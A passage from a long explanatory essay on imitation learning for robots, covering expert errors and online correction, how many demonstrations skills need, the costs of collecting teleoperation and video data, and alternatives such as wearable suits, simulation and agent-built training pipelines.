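An online learner avoids this because it decides which actions the robot carries out. The expert still gives a wrong label 5% of the time, but those labels do not move the robot, so the learner can reach the later steps and collect enough good labels there to outweigh the bad ones. Sriraman and colleagues describe an algorithm whose number of rounds grows with H², so going from 50 steps to 500 takes 100 times as many rounds. If the expert is consistent apart from the slips, a second algorithm removes the dependence on the horizon, even when the slip rate is unknown. This second algorithm works only if the slips are not too frequent and are spread over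 many different actions.

The noise that Zhang and colleagues recommend and an expert's slip both make the robot do something the expert did not intend. When engineers add the noise, however, they can store the action the expert chose as the label, whereas a slip is itself stored as the label.

Sriraman and colleagues ran their experiments on language models, not robots. In one, a small network had to learn to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after division by 7. Its expert was another network, which had a 20% chance of going wrong at each step and, once wrong, stayed wrong. Cloning failed completely. Two standard online methods, which query the expert, also failed, so querying was not enough. Methods based on the new theory learned the task perfectly. When the expert made no errors, cloning learned fastest.

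In a second experiment, on school mathematics problems, online methods did much better than cloning even with the cleaner expert. Foster and colleagues' theorem requires that the learner be able to reproduce the expert's policy, and this learner, about a quarter of the size of its expert, may not have been able to.

### Which conditions robots meet

Robot policies nearly always use the same network at every step, which meets one of Foster and colleagues' two conditions. They often fail the other because the expert senses things the robot cannot, so no network can reproduce the expert's policy. Online labels can't remove this limit, but they let the robot find the best compromise for the situations it actually gets into.

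Most robots also have continuous actions, so they are exposed to the growing deviations that Simchowitz and colleagues describe. Chunking is a good remedy for an arm that moves to target positions. It works less well for a walking robot, which falls if nothing corrects its balance, and for tasks in which the object moves independently of the arm.

The enormous figures for slips probably overstate the problem for teleoperation. For small η, the number of demonstrations needed grows roughly as e^(ηH), where ηH is the average number of slips per episode. An operator who averages one irreparable slip per episode would therefore have to give nearly three times as many demonstrations, whether the robot records 10 or 50 commands a second. But operators can easily correct most slips, and recordings of the corrections are themselves useful. Engineers can also mark the bad segments, as Ai and colleagues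 do for π0.7, whereas slips are unmarked in the theory.

However, online labelling would not have fixed the parcel robot's hesitation. Its operators paused out of habit, so they would probably have paused again if the robot had presented them with the same situation.

Whether to ask the expert to correct the learner's mistakes depends largely on how much harm a mistake does. A gripper that lands two centimetres from a parcel does no harm, and a person can easily show it how to recover. But when a robot drops a glass, the expert's correction comes too late, and practising the mistake means breaking more glasses. For such tasks, it makes more sense to disturb the expert slightly during the demonstrations, so that they show how to recover while the glass is still safely in the gripper.

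An expert does not have to watch the learner if the demonstrations already show how to recover from the mistakes the learner will make. But engineers seldom know all of these mistakes in advance. Where a failed attempt does little harm, the most dependable way to find them is to let the robot try, with someone ready to take over.

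## How many examples a skill takes

Someone has to record enough demonstrations for a robot to attempt a task before anyone can correct its mistakes. Proofs such as those by Foster and colleagues show how many are enough under idealised conditions, but an engineer can't use them to work out how many a particular arm needs to pick up a ball. Researchers measure that by training policies on different numbers of demonstrations and counting the successes.

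The number of examples a robot needs depends mainly on what the skill has to cover. About 100 demonstrations can be enough for one simple task on one table. A robot needs about 1,600, spread over some 32 places, to do a task of similar difficulty in places it has never seen. Fitting a peg into a hole can take a few hundred demonstrations or many thousands, depending on how tight the fit is. For robots meant to attempt almost any household job, companies have collected more than 100,000 hours of recordings, and the robots still fail often.

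### One task on one table

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) measured the simplest case on an SO-101, a robot arm whose parts cost a few hundred dollars. The robot had 30 seconds to pick up a green felt ball and put it in a basket, ignoring two red balls. One operator recorded the demonstrations by teleoperation. Cowling trained four policies on sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations, and tested every trained model on the same ten arrangements of the balls. With some extra tests, this came to 1,340 scored episodes.

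Two of the policies, ACT and Diffusion Policy, had no prior training on robot data, although the part that processes images had been pretrained on photographs. The other two, SmolVLA and Physical Intelligence's π0.5, are vision-language-action models pretrained on recordings of other robots. The table shows how often each policy succeeded. Most figures are based on 40 episodes, but those for Diffusion Policy are based on 20 to 50.

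| Policy | 12 demonstrations | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 3% | 28% | 45% | 93% | 88% |
| π0.5 | 40% | 70% | 68% | 75% | 73% |
| SmolVLA | 5% | 10% | 53% | 35% | 38% |
| Diffusion Policy | 0% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 40% |

ACT succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts with 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 with 100. The demonstrations averaged 17 seconds, so 100 of them total less than half an hour. At 30 images a second, that is about 51,000 labelled moments, a fifth of the number of situations OBELIX could distinguish with its 18 yes-or-no readings. ACT's two cameras could distinguish far more situations than that, so it relied heavily on generalisation.

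Pretraining helped π0.5 most when demonstrations were scarce. With 25 demonstrations, it did about as well as it did with more, and far better than ACT. From 100 onwards, ACT was ahead by 15 to 18 points, but 40 episodes are too few to tell whether a difference of that size is real. When Cowling tested the same model twice on the same ten arrangements, the number of successes changed by two on average. The room was also darker when Cowling tested π0.5.

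Each policy trained for a fixed number of steps, however much data it had, so π0.5 went over each recorded moment 31 times with 12 demonstrations but only about twice with 200. Longer training might have raised the figures for more than 25 demonstrations, so they don't show that π0.5 had nothing to learn from the extra data.

In recordings of the tests, ACT usually closed its gripper in the wrong place when trained on 12 demonstrations. With 25 or 50, it reached the ball in most episodes but often lost it. With 100, it reached the ball in 59 of 60 episodes and delivered nearly every ball it carried. π0.5 already found the ball in almost every episode after 25 demonstrations, and most of its remaining failures came from grasping. This fits the earlier observation that pretraining teaches a robot more about what things are than about how to handle them.

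Some failures came from pauses in the demonstrations rather than from having too few of them. The operator had waited a median of 2.8 seconds before moving, and Diffusion Policy learned to wait too, failing to start in 106 of 110 episodes. After Cowling cut the waiting from the same demonstrations, it failed to start in only 15 of 150. SmolVLA, trained on the uncut recordings, failed to start in 94 of 200. With 200 demonstrations, it succeeded in 71% of the episodes it did start, so the fall in its row of the table does not mean that it lost skill.

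Longer action chunks can carry a policy past a pause, which fits most of these results. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA predicted about 1.6 seconds of movement at a time, less than the typical wait, while ACT predicted 3.3 seconds. But π0.5 predicted no further ahead than SmolVLA and never froze, so chunk length can't be the whole explanation.

The method of fine-tuning mattered even more for π0.5. The figures in the table come from training its whole action expert, a sixth of the model. An earlier attempt used a popular method that needs fewer computing resources and adjusted only 0.07% of the model. It succeeded in 4 of 110 episodes and did no better with more demonstrations. In a small trial, a tenfold increase in the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) raised one model trained this way from 0 to 5 successes in 10. Someone who had tried only the first version might have spent weeks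 recording more demonstrations without improving the results.

### The same task in new places

Cowling's robot worked on one table with balls in positions that the demonstrations covered. A robot for sale has to pour water in a kitchen its makers have never visited. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes experiments on how many rooms and objects the demonstrations must include before a robot can do this. The researchers, mostly at Tsinghua University, collected over 40,000 demonstrations with a handheld gripper, which people can carry from place to place without a robot, and ran more than 15,000 tests on a real robot.

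The researchers started with two tasks, pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its mat. One experiment varied only the object, a second only the place, and a third both together. Each had 32 variations, with 120 demonstrations per variation. The researchers then trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of the variations, using all or only a fraction of the demonstrations for each. Every test used objects or places that were not in the policy's training data. Testers scored each stage of the task, and a perfect attempt scored 1.

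The shortfall from a perfect score followed a power law:

1 − score = β × Xᵅ

Here X is the number of objects, places or object-place pairs, and β and α are constants fitted to the results, with α negative. For the mouse task, policies trained on 32 pairs scored 0.933, and the researchers predict that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs. Those two figures imply an α of roughly −0.5, so halving the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 takes about four times as many pairs.

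More demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. Scores levelled off at about 400 demonstrations for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32, which is 50 per pair each time. In another experiment, with 16 places and four objects in each, 800 demonstrations worked about as well as the full set of more than 6,400.

Every demonstration in one kitchen has the same worktop, window and tiles, so the policy has no way to tell that these don't matter. It may learn to find the mug by its distance from the tap, much as Pomerleau's network learned to steer by a ditch. More demonstrations in that kitchen will also fit the mistaken rule, but a single demonstration in a second kitchen can contradict it.

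The researchers therefore recommend recording demonstrations in as many places as possible, with a different object and 50 demonstrations in each. They tested this advice on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the demonstrations in one afternoon, and the policies succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of attempts in eight new places. The success rates for the four tasks had standard deviations of 10 to 19 percentage points across places, so a policy could still work less well in a particular customer's kitchen.

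These results also depended on examples beyond the 1,600 demonstrations, because the policies used an image network pretrained on a large collection of pictures. When the researchers trained the same network from scratch, the score for pouring water fell from 0.90 to 0.03. *CogACT2* (2026), which describes a fairly small vision-language-action model, reports that pretraining brought particularly large gains under distribution shift. So π0.5 might have an advantage over ACT in an unfamiliar room, which Cowling did not test, even though it had no clear advantage with 100 demonstrations on a familiar table.

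Newer work also casts doubt on the prediction of 0.99. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Choose What to Manipulate*, trained policies to handle whichever object in a cluttered scene was marked with a box on the camera image. They collected 1,600 demonstrations for each of four tasks, covering 16 kinds of object in four places. Again, variety helped more than repeats, and success reached about 85%. But as the number of objects grew, the scores approached a ceiling below 1. A power law with no ceiling predicts that enough places will bring the score as close to 1 as desired. If there is a ceiling, even 1,191 places may not bring it to 0.99.

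The two results do not directly conflict, because Wu and colleagues varied the kinds of object and used only four places, which may have set the ceiling. The Tsinghua researchers also considered a formula with a ceiling, but decided that six data points were too few to fit one. Testing their prediction would take about 60,000 demonstrations, at 50 per pair.

### Finer precision

Places and objects are less of a problem in a factory, where the same part arrives at the same spot all day. The difficulty there is accuracy. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, had a simulated arm insert a square peg into a square hole, and varied the clearance between them from 10 mm down to 4 mm. For each clearance they trained policies on different numbers of demonstrations, fitted a line to the results, and used it to estimate how many demonstrations a given success rate would take. The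 estimates followed this law:

log N = m / (P − c) + n

N is the number of demonstrations and P is the clearance. The constants m and n depend on the success rate the engineer wants. As the clearance approaches the constant c, the number of demonstrations grows towards infinity. For peg insertion, c is 2.35 mm, and for a 50% success rate m is 8.59 and n is 7.62.

The published constants make sense only if the logarithm is to base 2. With natural logarithms, the line for a 10 mm clearance would imply a failure rate of about 350% after 200 demonstrations, whereas base 2 gives a plausible 75%. At 5 mm, log₂ N = 8.59 / 2.65 + 7.62 = 10.86, so N is about 1,860. The table compares the law with the separate line for each clearance.

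| Clearance | Demonstrations for 50% success, by the law | By the line for that clearance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 430 | 350 |
| 7 mm | 710 | 630 |
| 6 mm | 1,000 | 1,360 |
| 5 mm | 1,860 | 1,970 |
| 4 mm | 7,300 | 5,300 |

Reducing the clearance from 10 mm to 5 mm roughly quadruples the number of demonstrations needed, and reducing it to 4 mm quadruples the number again. By the same formula, a clearance of 3 mm would take 1.9 million demonstrations.

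The training sets that Xu and colleagues give as examples contain 200 to 2,000 demonstrations, so both figures for 4 mm appear to be extrapolations rather than measurements. The 3 mm figure is also outside the tested clearances. Higher success rates require even more extrapolation, since the law gives about 2,300 demonstrations for 90% success at 10 mm and about 300,000 at 5 mm.

The evidence for the exact shape of the law is also weaker than it looks. Each curve is based on five clearances, with one trained policy for each combination of clearance and training-set size. The curves for 50%, 70% and 90% success all fit well, but they are not independent, because the researchers calculated all three from the same lines. They also found the pattern in two other simulated tasks, stacking blocks and rolling a ball to a target, but have not yet tested it on a real robot. I trust the general finding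 that the last few millimetres take far more examples than the first more than I trust any particular number.

Engineers may find the results on what changes c most useful. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised c from 2.35 mm to 3.85 mm. Replacing the expert with one that was worse at the task lowered c to 1.27 mm. The original expert, a cautious program, made two extra corrections at the mouth of the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 mm. The new one went straight in and succeeded about half the time, and the researchers kept only its successes.

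They attribute the improvement to clearer demonstrations. If the peg is in nearly the same position before, during and after a correction, the policy has to learn different actions for nearly identical images. Hesitant operators caused a similar problem for Huang's parcel robot. A lower c doesn't guarantee fewer demonstrations at every clearance, because m and n can change too. But where the fit is tight, a better camera or a more decisive expert is probably worth trying before recording another thousand demonstrations.

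### Many tasks at once

If every task needed its own 100 demonstrations, a robot with a thousand skills would need 100,000. Early systems with many skills were not far from this rate. Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, list one system with about 26,000 demonstrations for 100 tasks (260 per task) and another with 130,000 for 744 tasks (175 per task). For complex work with two arms, they cite about 8,000 per task.

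Companies now hope to avoid collecting so many examples for each task by training one model on a very large and varied collection. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) describes a model trained on nine kinds of robot, and *UniWAM* (2026) describes one that also learns from first-person video of people. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) trains a model on 100,000 hours of data from people using handheld grippers, then adapts it with another 10,000 hours, mostly from robots. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) compares four sizes of collection on tasks outside the training data.

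| Model | Amounts compared | What more data bought |
|---|---|---|
| *UniWAM* | 250 to 5,000 hours of robot data | Steadily lower prediction error and more successes; human recordings began to help at 1,000 hours |
| *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* | 3,000 to 20,000 hours | Success still rising at the largest amount |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | 2,500 to 20,000 hours | Steadily lower prediction error |
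| *GE-Act 2.0* | 300 to 30,000 hours | Success on one robot up from 17.1% to 44.1% |

These papers count hours, but at 17 seconds each, as on Cowling's table, 100,000 hours would be about 21 million demonstrations.

More data helped in all four comparisons, and none reached a point where it stopped helping. But the gains are slow. In *GE-Act 2.0*, a hundredfold increase in data reduced the failure rate only from 82.9% to 55.9%, and the comparison did not hold computing constant, so the extra data may not account for all of the improvement.

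Four data points are too few to forecast reliably how many hours of data such a robot would need to reach 90%, because they don't show which curve its progress will follow. The last step, from 5,000 to 30,000 hours, added 16.8 points. If every further sixfold increase adds as many, the robot will need about 4 million hours. If each one instead cuts the failure rate by the same proportion as the last step did, it will need nearly 4 billion.

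A large collection also reduces the data needed to add a new skill. Xiaomi fine-tuned its full model on four difficult tasks with an average of less than 10 hours of data per task, and it succeeded in 75% of attempts, compared with 40% for π0.5. On a robot with little data of its own, the largest GE-Act model flipped objects successfully in 20% of attempts, though the collection contained only 1.2 hours of flipping on that robot. Both success rates are too low to satisfy a customer. A robot that needs several more hours of demonstrations after 100,000 hours of preparation, and still fails one time in four, is far from learning a job by watching it once.

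### A thousand tasks from one demonstration each

Dreczkowski and colleagues, at Imperial College London, reached a similar success rate with one demonstration per task. In 17 hours they taught a robot 1,000 everyday tasks, about one a minute. It then succeeded in 78.25% of 2,000 attempts at those tasks, and in 68% of 200 attempts at tasks with objects it had not seen.

They did this by leaving much less for the robot to learn. Their system, MT3, divides each task into getting the gripper into position and handling the object. It works as follows:

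1. The system finds the stored demonstration that best matches the instruction and the shape of the object.
2. It estimates how the new object's position and angle differ from those in the demonstration.
3. A conventional motion planner moves the gripper to the corresponding starting point.
4. The robot replays the recorded movement.

MT3 uses geometry to calculate how to reach a mug that has moved or turned, whereas ordinary behaviour cloning would have to learn this from examples. Pomerleau likewise calculated recovery steering for ALVINN. In controlled tests on a smaller set of tasks, MT3 with three demonstrations per task did better than behaviour cloning with 50.

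The 1,000 tasks contain 534 distinct kinds of movement, because opening two different boxes counts as two tasks. Each task involves only one interaction with one object. The robot can't correct itself once the replay begins, so it struggles with cloth that folds unexpectedly and with plugs that need millimetre accuracy.

MT3's early advantage may not last as demonstrations accumulate, because it replays one recording at a time and can't combine what several have in common. Its performance levelled off near 50 demonstrations per task, while behaviour cloning was still improving quickly, and Dreczkowski and colleagues expect cloning to overtake it eventually. Cloning also benefited from variety in their tests, doing about as well with 150 demonstrations spread over 50 tasks as with 600 spread over 12.

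*Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses a general-purpose AI model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to remove some of the rigidity. The model breaks a few demonstrations into steps, carries them out with existing tools for grasping and movement, and checks the result of each step before going on. The system does not retrain any model for a new task. It succeeded in 99.9% of attempts on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, and in 92.4% on a version with changes to the lighting, layout and cameras. In a small test, adding two skills learned from three demonstrations raised success from 0 in 6 attempts to 4 in 6. These results come from simulation, and people had to build the tools first.

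### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks engineering of this kind should fill in for data that does not exist yet. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) writes that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train large vision-language models. The largest robot dataset reported at the time contained about one year of recordings and had taken just under a year to collect. At that rate, collecting as much robot data would take about 100,000 years.

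Goldberg doubts that other sources can close the gap soon. Simulators work well for flying and walking but are unreliable for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a gripper drop a glass. Videos show people doing almost everything, but researchers cannot yet recover exact finger movements from them. Goldberg accepts that learning from data will probably prevail eventually and disagrees only about how soon.

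In the meantime, Goldberg wants companies to combine learning with conventional methods, such as formulas for joint angles and programs that plan a path around obstacles. Engineers can test and repair each part separately, which helps make a robot reliable enough to sell. Once sold, the robot collects data as it works. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years this way as its machines sorted more than 100 million packages.

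But the rate of collection can change. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a blog post about the argument, points to larger fleets of robots and to simulation. It puts Physical Intelligence's first collection at about 10,000 hours in a year, which is roughly the one year of data that Goldberg had in mind. IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* reports that the company Scale AI collected more than 100,000 hours, or over 11 years of recordings, in a single year, and Xiaomi's collection is of similar size. If 10,000 people each spent 2,000 hours a year recording with handheld grippers, they would reach 100,000 years of data in about 44 years, which is slow but conceivable.

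A robot also probably needs less data of its own than a language model does, because pretraining on text and images already supplies part of what it has to know. Nobody knows how much robot data it needs to learn the rest, but there is no particular reason to expect 100,000 years of it.

Roboticists held a public debate on this disagreement at a conference in Atlanta in May 2025, which Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) wrote up in Science Robotics as *Data will solve robotics and automation*. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* includes the remark that "we'll probably need both data and models". MT3 supports this view, since it needed fewer demonstrations because it used geometry, but would probably do worse than a purely learned policy once there were enough demonstrations.

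The experiments on new places also show a weakness in Goldberg's plan, which is that a working robot mostly records the same tasks again and again. Ambi's 22 years of recordings cover a huge range of parcels but only a few kinds of job, and a robot probably learns very little about folding a towel from its hundred-millionth parcel. To collect examples of towel folding, the company would have to find work for its robots in many other places, or pay people to fold towels there with a gripper.

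## What examples cost and what can replace human demonstrators

A company that needs towel-folding examples from many homes can buy them. In November 2026, 喻 reported that Chinese suppliers charged 500 to 1,000 yuan (about $75 to $150) an hour for teleoperated recordings and 100 to 200 yuan an hour for recordings from portable devices such as handheld grippers. First-person video, which people film with head-mounted cameras while they work, cost as little as 40 to 50 yuan an hour to produce. The San Francisco company Encord charges clients up to $1,000 an hour for robot training data, according to the Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job*.

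Researchers are trying to cut these costs by recording examples without the robot, using far less of the operator's time, or training without any human demonstration of the task. All these methods still depend on knowledge of what the robot should do, but in some of them that knowledge comes from a simulator, a success test or a model trained on other data instead of a demonstrator.

### What a usable hour costs

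Potter points out that teleoperation is expensive because it takes both a real robot and a person to operate it. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* (2026), from a newsletter on Chinese industry, estimates the cost using figures from the robot maker AgiBot. In June 2025, a reporter at AgiBot's data site watched one station, set up as a drinks shop, record about 200 clips in a day. Clips in the company's public dataset average 10.7 seconds, so one operator and one robot produced about 36 minutes of recordings in a full working day.

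The average for the whole site was much lower. The site collected about a million clips in nine months. If it had 100 robots throughout, each robot averaged 37 clips a day, or 6.6 minutes of footage.

| Cost of one usable hour | At the busy station | At the site's average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's wages | 265 to 416 yuan | 1,431 to 2,244 yuan |
| Robot's loss of value | 473 yuan | 2,555 yuan |
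| Total | about 740 to 890 yuan | about 3,990 to 4,800 yuan |

The newsletter assumes wages of 21 to 26 yuan an hour and a humanoid robot that costs 308,100 yuan and lasts three years. The right-hand column is less reliable, because the site may have had fewer robots in its early months. But even the busy station's costs are near the top of the price range, and they exclude rent, annotation, quality checks and the second worker who resets the scene for some tasks.

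A cheaper robot greatly reduces the cost of each usable hour. *Building a robotics research setup that lives next to my desk* (Plappert, 2026) describes an industrial-grade arm with two cameras and teleoperation controls for under €5,000, or roughly 40,000 yuan. At the busy station's rate, this equipment would add about 60 yuan to each usable hour. The $99,000 humanoid that Fortune (2026) describes would add about 1,000 yuan, so it makes little sense to record on a humanoid if the task needs only an arm.

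Rejected recordings also raise the cost. At a training site in Shandong, operators have to redo any take that fails the quality check, and the failed take doesn't count towards their daily quota. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, describes a similar rule on a platform where members of the public film household tasks. The reporter filmed for about 30 minutes, but the platform accepted only 20-odd minutes and paid less than 10 yuan. The basic rate was 20 yuan per accepted hour, with bonuses for long days, and the device cost 19 to 39 yuan a day to rent. At the basic rate, it takes about one to two accepted hours a day to cover the rent. A customer may still reject recordings that the platform has accepted and paid for.

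### One cup of coffee, all day

Fernando Flores, a "senior robotic pilot" at Encord, can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. Flores moves mechanical controllers to make a pair of robot arms lift the pot, fill a mug and put the pot back. Flores then checks for spills, empties the mug into the pot by hand and starts again, hundreds of times. The repetition can cause discomfort. Another operator scatters batteries, pens and scissors over a desk for the arms to tidy away, and a third plugs cables into penny-sized sockets all day.

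Flores still often spills coffee, and deletes the recording when that happens. This keeps examples of bad pouring out of the training data, but it also removes any example of what to do after a spill, which the robot will probably need to know. For π0.7, Ai and colleagues kept failed attempts like these and marked the mistakes.

Flores told the reporter that "there actually is critical thinking" in the work. Between takes, Flores moves the mug and rearranges the counter, which gives the policy some of the variety it needs.

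Much of this work can move to places with lower wages. Tutor Intelligence, a company in Massachusetts, has 100 robots that people operate from Mexico, the Philippines and Boston. Filming chores takes less equipment than operating a robot. Scroll.in describes Gao Bo, a stay-at-home mother in her fifties who films herself doing chores for six hours a day at 20 yuan ($3) an hour. Entrepreneur reports pay of up to $50 an hour for similar work. A garment worker whom 易 interviewed gets an extra 10 yuan an hour for wearing a camera while sewing as usual.

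### After the recording

Li Yonglu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University told 喻 that processing first-person video costs about as much as filming it. People have to cut long videos into separate tasks and describe each one in words. An unnamed industry expert gave the news outlet ChinaTalk a much higher estimate for processing, 500 to 700 yuan an hour, compared with about 100 yuan for filming. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* repeats this estimate.

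The two estimates may describe different products. Recordings from portable devices sell for 100 to 300 yuan an hour, according to 易, so suppliers can't be spending 600 yuan or more on most of them. The higher figure is more plausible for special orders, where the customer chooses the lighting, background and movements, or needs a three-dimensional reconstruction of the hands. Some contracts also forbid suppliers to resell the recordings, so they may be unable to spread the cost of such an order over several customers.

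Buying cheap data does not avoid these costs. Li Minglei, co-founder of a robotics company, complained that some recordings on the market are imprecise and badly labelled, so buyers have to sort through them. Li Yonglu's team also pays to store recordings it doesn't currently need, because it is reluctant to delete data it has paid for.

The team then has to test the trained models on real robots. In 2025, Li Yonglu's team took part in an evaluation that used dozens of people and about a hundred robots for two months, in two shifts. There were 20 attempts at each task, which gives only a rough estimate of the success rate. A robot that succeeds in 15 of 20 attempts could have a true success rate from about 53% to 89%.

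Estimates of the cost of training vary even more widely. Li passed on an industry estimate that a company may spend 10 to 20 times the cost of obtaining a usable hour on computing, and another 30 times that cost on fine-tuning and running the finished model. These multiples cannot hold in general, because Li also put the cost of a usable hour at 100 to 1,000 yuan, and a computer takes as long to process a cheap hour as an expensive one. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* puts computing at only tens of yuan per usable hour. The higher estimate may include everything a company tries before it has a working model. Under either estimate, as Li points out, a team often discovers bad recordings only after it has paid to train on them.

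Suppliers and buyers also have conflicting interests. Once a supplier has set up a room, it wants to record as many hours there as possible, but the buyer needs variety. The Tsinghua experiments on new places suggested recording 50 demonstrations in each place. At 17 seconds per demonstration, the supplier would have to move after 14 minutes of recording.

### Recording without the robot

*SuperSuit* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a wearable frame with arm joints that match those of a two-armed robot on wheels. A person can use it to control the robot, or wear it to do the task without the robot. In both cases the computer records the same 22 numbers for the arms, grippers, torso and wheels, so engineers can train one policy on both kinds of recording.

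The arm labels are changes in joint angle, which makes them less sensitive to errors in the suit's sensors. If a sensor reads 2 degrees too high, it records a movement from 25 to 30 degrees as one from 27 to 32, but the change is 5 degrees either way. In a crate-stacking task, a policy trained on changes succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts, while one trained on absolute angles succeeded in 1.

An operator stacking crates recorded 13.2 episodes an hour with the robot and 32.5 without it, because nobody had to wait for the robot to move, reset or recover from a failure. A set of 410 episodes, ten of them recorded with the robot, took about 13 hours, while 410 teleoperated episodes took 31. The policy trained on the first set succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts and the policy trained on the second in 15 of 20, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

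The ten robot episodes were essential. The table shows success rates for policies trained on smaller sets.

| Training set | Picking and placing | Collecting blocks | Stacking crates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 robot episodes | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 110 suit episodes | 35% | 10% | 5% |
| 10 robot and 100 suit episodes | 85% | 60% | 40% |
| 110 robot episodes | 85% | 65% | 40% |

Chen and colleagues do not know exactly why so few robot episodes helped so much. The suit recordings show a person's arms, so the robot episodes may have taught the policy what the robot's arms look like. Or they may have taught it how objects behave when the robot touches them.

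The suit saved about 30 hours of robot time over the 410 episodes, but only 18 hours of the operator's time. The operator, who had about 1,000 hours of experience, still had to know how to do the task. Chen and colleagues tested only one such expert, so a beginner might save less.

Annotation also becomes a larger share of the work as recording gets faster. Marking the steps of a crate-stacking episode by hand took 37 seconds, a third of the time needed to record it with the suit. This fell to 15 seconds when the operator described the task aloud while doing it, a language model used the description to propose where each step began, and a person corrected the proposals.

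### Video of people at work

A camera is cheaper than a wearable frame, and the person wearing the camera may be doing the job anyway. But the video doesn't contain robot actions, so software has to estimate how the person's hands moved. Those estimates serve as rough labels during pretraining.

EconoTimes describes a research project called EgoScale, which used 20,854 hours of such video from 9,869 places. On a robot hand with 22 independent movements, the average success rate was 54% higher than without pretraining. For folding shirts, the success rate reached up to 88% after a single robot demonstration. But the researchers had already trained the model on matched human and robot demonstrations. The results therefore do not show how well a robot can learn from human video alone, and the count of one demonstration excludes much of the robot data used.

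NVIDIA's GR00T 2, released in November 2026, provides clearer evidence about the video's contribution. NVIDIA pretrained it on more than 400,000 hours of first-person video, together with recordings from handheld grippers and teleoperation. Average progress on 72 tasks reportedly rose from 50% with none of the human video to 70% with all of it. Progress counts partly finished tasks, so the robot did not necessarily complete 70% of them.

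How much video saves over teleoperation depends on which estimate of processing costs is right. At 80 to 100 yuan an hour for filming and processing, 400,000 hours of video would cost 32 to 40 million yuan, compared with 200 to 400 million for the same amount of teleoperation. At ChinaTalk's figures, the video would cost 240 to 320 million yuan, and most of the saving would disappear.

Video also misses much of what the person knows. The garment worker can feel whether the cloth is aligned and adjust the pressure, but a camera doesn't record touch or force. The person still supplies the right action, and the pose-estimating software and matched robot demonstrations translate it, with some loss, into movements the robot can make.

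More video helps only if it shows something new. Li Zhongyu of the Chinese University of Hong Kong told 易 that playing the same clip 100,000 times adds hours but hardly any useful information. The retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours in two years with the help of up to 600,000 people. The value of those hours will depend on how varied the people's jobs are. Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told the news site Rest of World that using teleoperation and human video to prepare robots for arbitrary environments is "very unproven", though not a crazy idea.

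### Demonstrating only the difficult parts

Once a robot can do most of a job, people can demonstrate only corrections, as they did for π*0.6. Encord plans to open a centre where people make such corrections remotely. Its co-founder Ulrik Hansen expects hundreds of operators to learn where the robots fail, after which the company can move the work to cheaper locations.

Such an operator no longer has to stay with one robot. If each of ten robots needs help 5% of the time, one person could in principle look after all ten. If the problems occurred at random, two or more robots would need help at once about 9% of the time, and at least one would have to wait. That delay would be acceptable in a parcel warehouse, but not if the waiting robot were carrying hot soup.

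The robot must first work well enough for a customer to accept it. In Yicai Global's *China’s Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck*, Xi Yue, co-founder of the robot maker Robotera, suggests a level of about 70 out of 100 before deployment. Ordinary demonstrations can bring a robot to that level. After deployment, the operator must still know the right action but spends less time demonstrating what the robot has already learned.

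### Many versions of one task

Engineers can also multiply examples in a simulator. World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026) describes how the company reconstructs a real task as a simulation, then creates thousands of versions with different objects, clutter and physical properties. World Labs reports that robots trained this way learned complex tasks without real-world training data and worked reliably for hours. The company is promoting its own technology, so it has an interest in this result.

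A recorded demonstration can still be used after some changes to the scene. If the worktop changes colour, a recorded grasp of a mug is still correct. If the mug moves ten centimetres to the left, the new grasp can be calculated geometrically from the recorded one, as in MT3. But if the mug becomes heavier or more slippery, neither the recording nor geometry shows how hard to grip it. Trying different grips in a simulator can show which ones work, but only if the simulator models slipping correctly.

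### Agents that build the training

AI agents can now do much of the engineering as well. *Cléo* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that develops robot policies without any human demonstrations of the task. The agent builds a simulated environment, generates training data there and trains a policy, then repeats the process to develop a policy that works on a real robot. It reasons slowly during development, but the policy the robot runs can react in real time. The paper reports that the method works for tasks that require quick reactions, precision, force or coordination between several arms.

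Cléo removes the demonstrator, but it still needs ways to find the right action and check it. The agent has learned from a great deal of human writing and code, the simulator contains assumptions about how objects move, and some test has to tell good attempts from bad ones.

*Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck* (O'Shei, 2026) makes a related objection to an earlier project in which coding agents built simulations and wrote reward functions for tasks such as dropping a syringe into a disposal box. The method needs fewer demonstrations, but the policy learns to succeed under the simulator's assumptions, not with the friction, loose gears and noisy sensors of a real arm. An agent that writes both the simulation and the reward could also make the same mistake in both. If it assumes that a syringe always falls when the gripper opens, the policy can score perfectly in simulation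 but fail when a real syringe sticks to a rubber fingertip.

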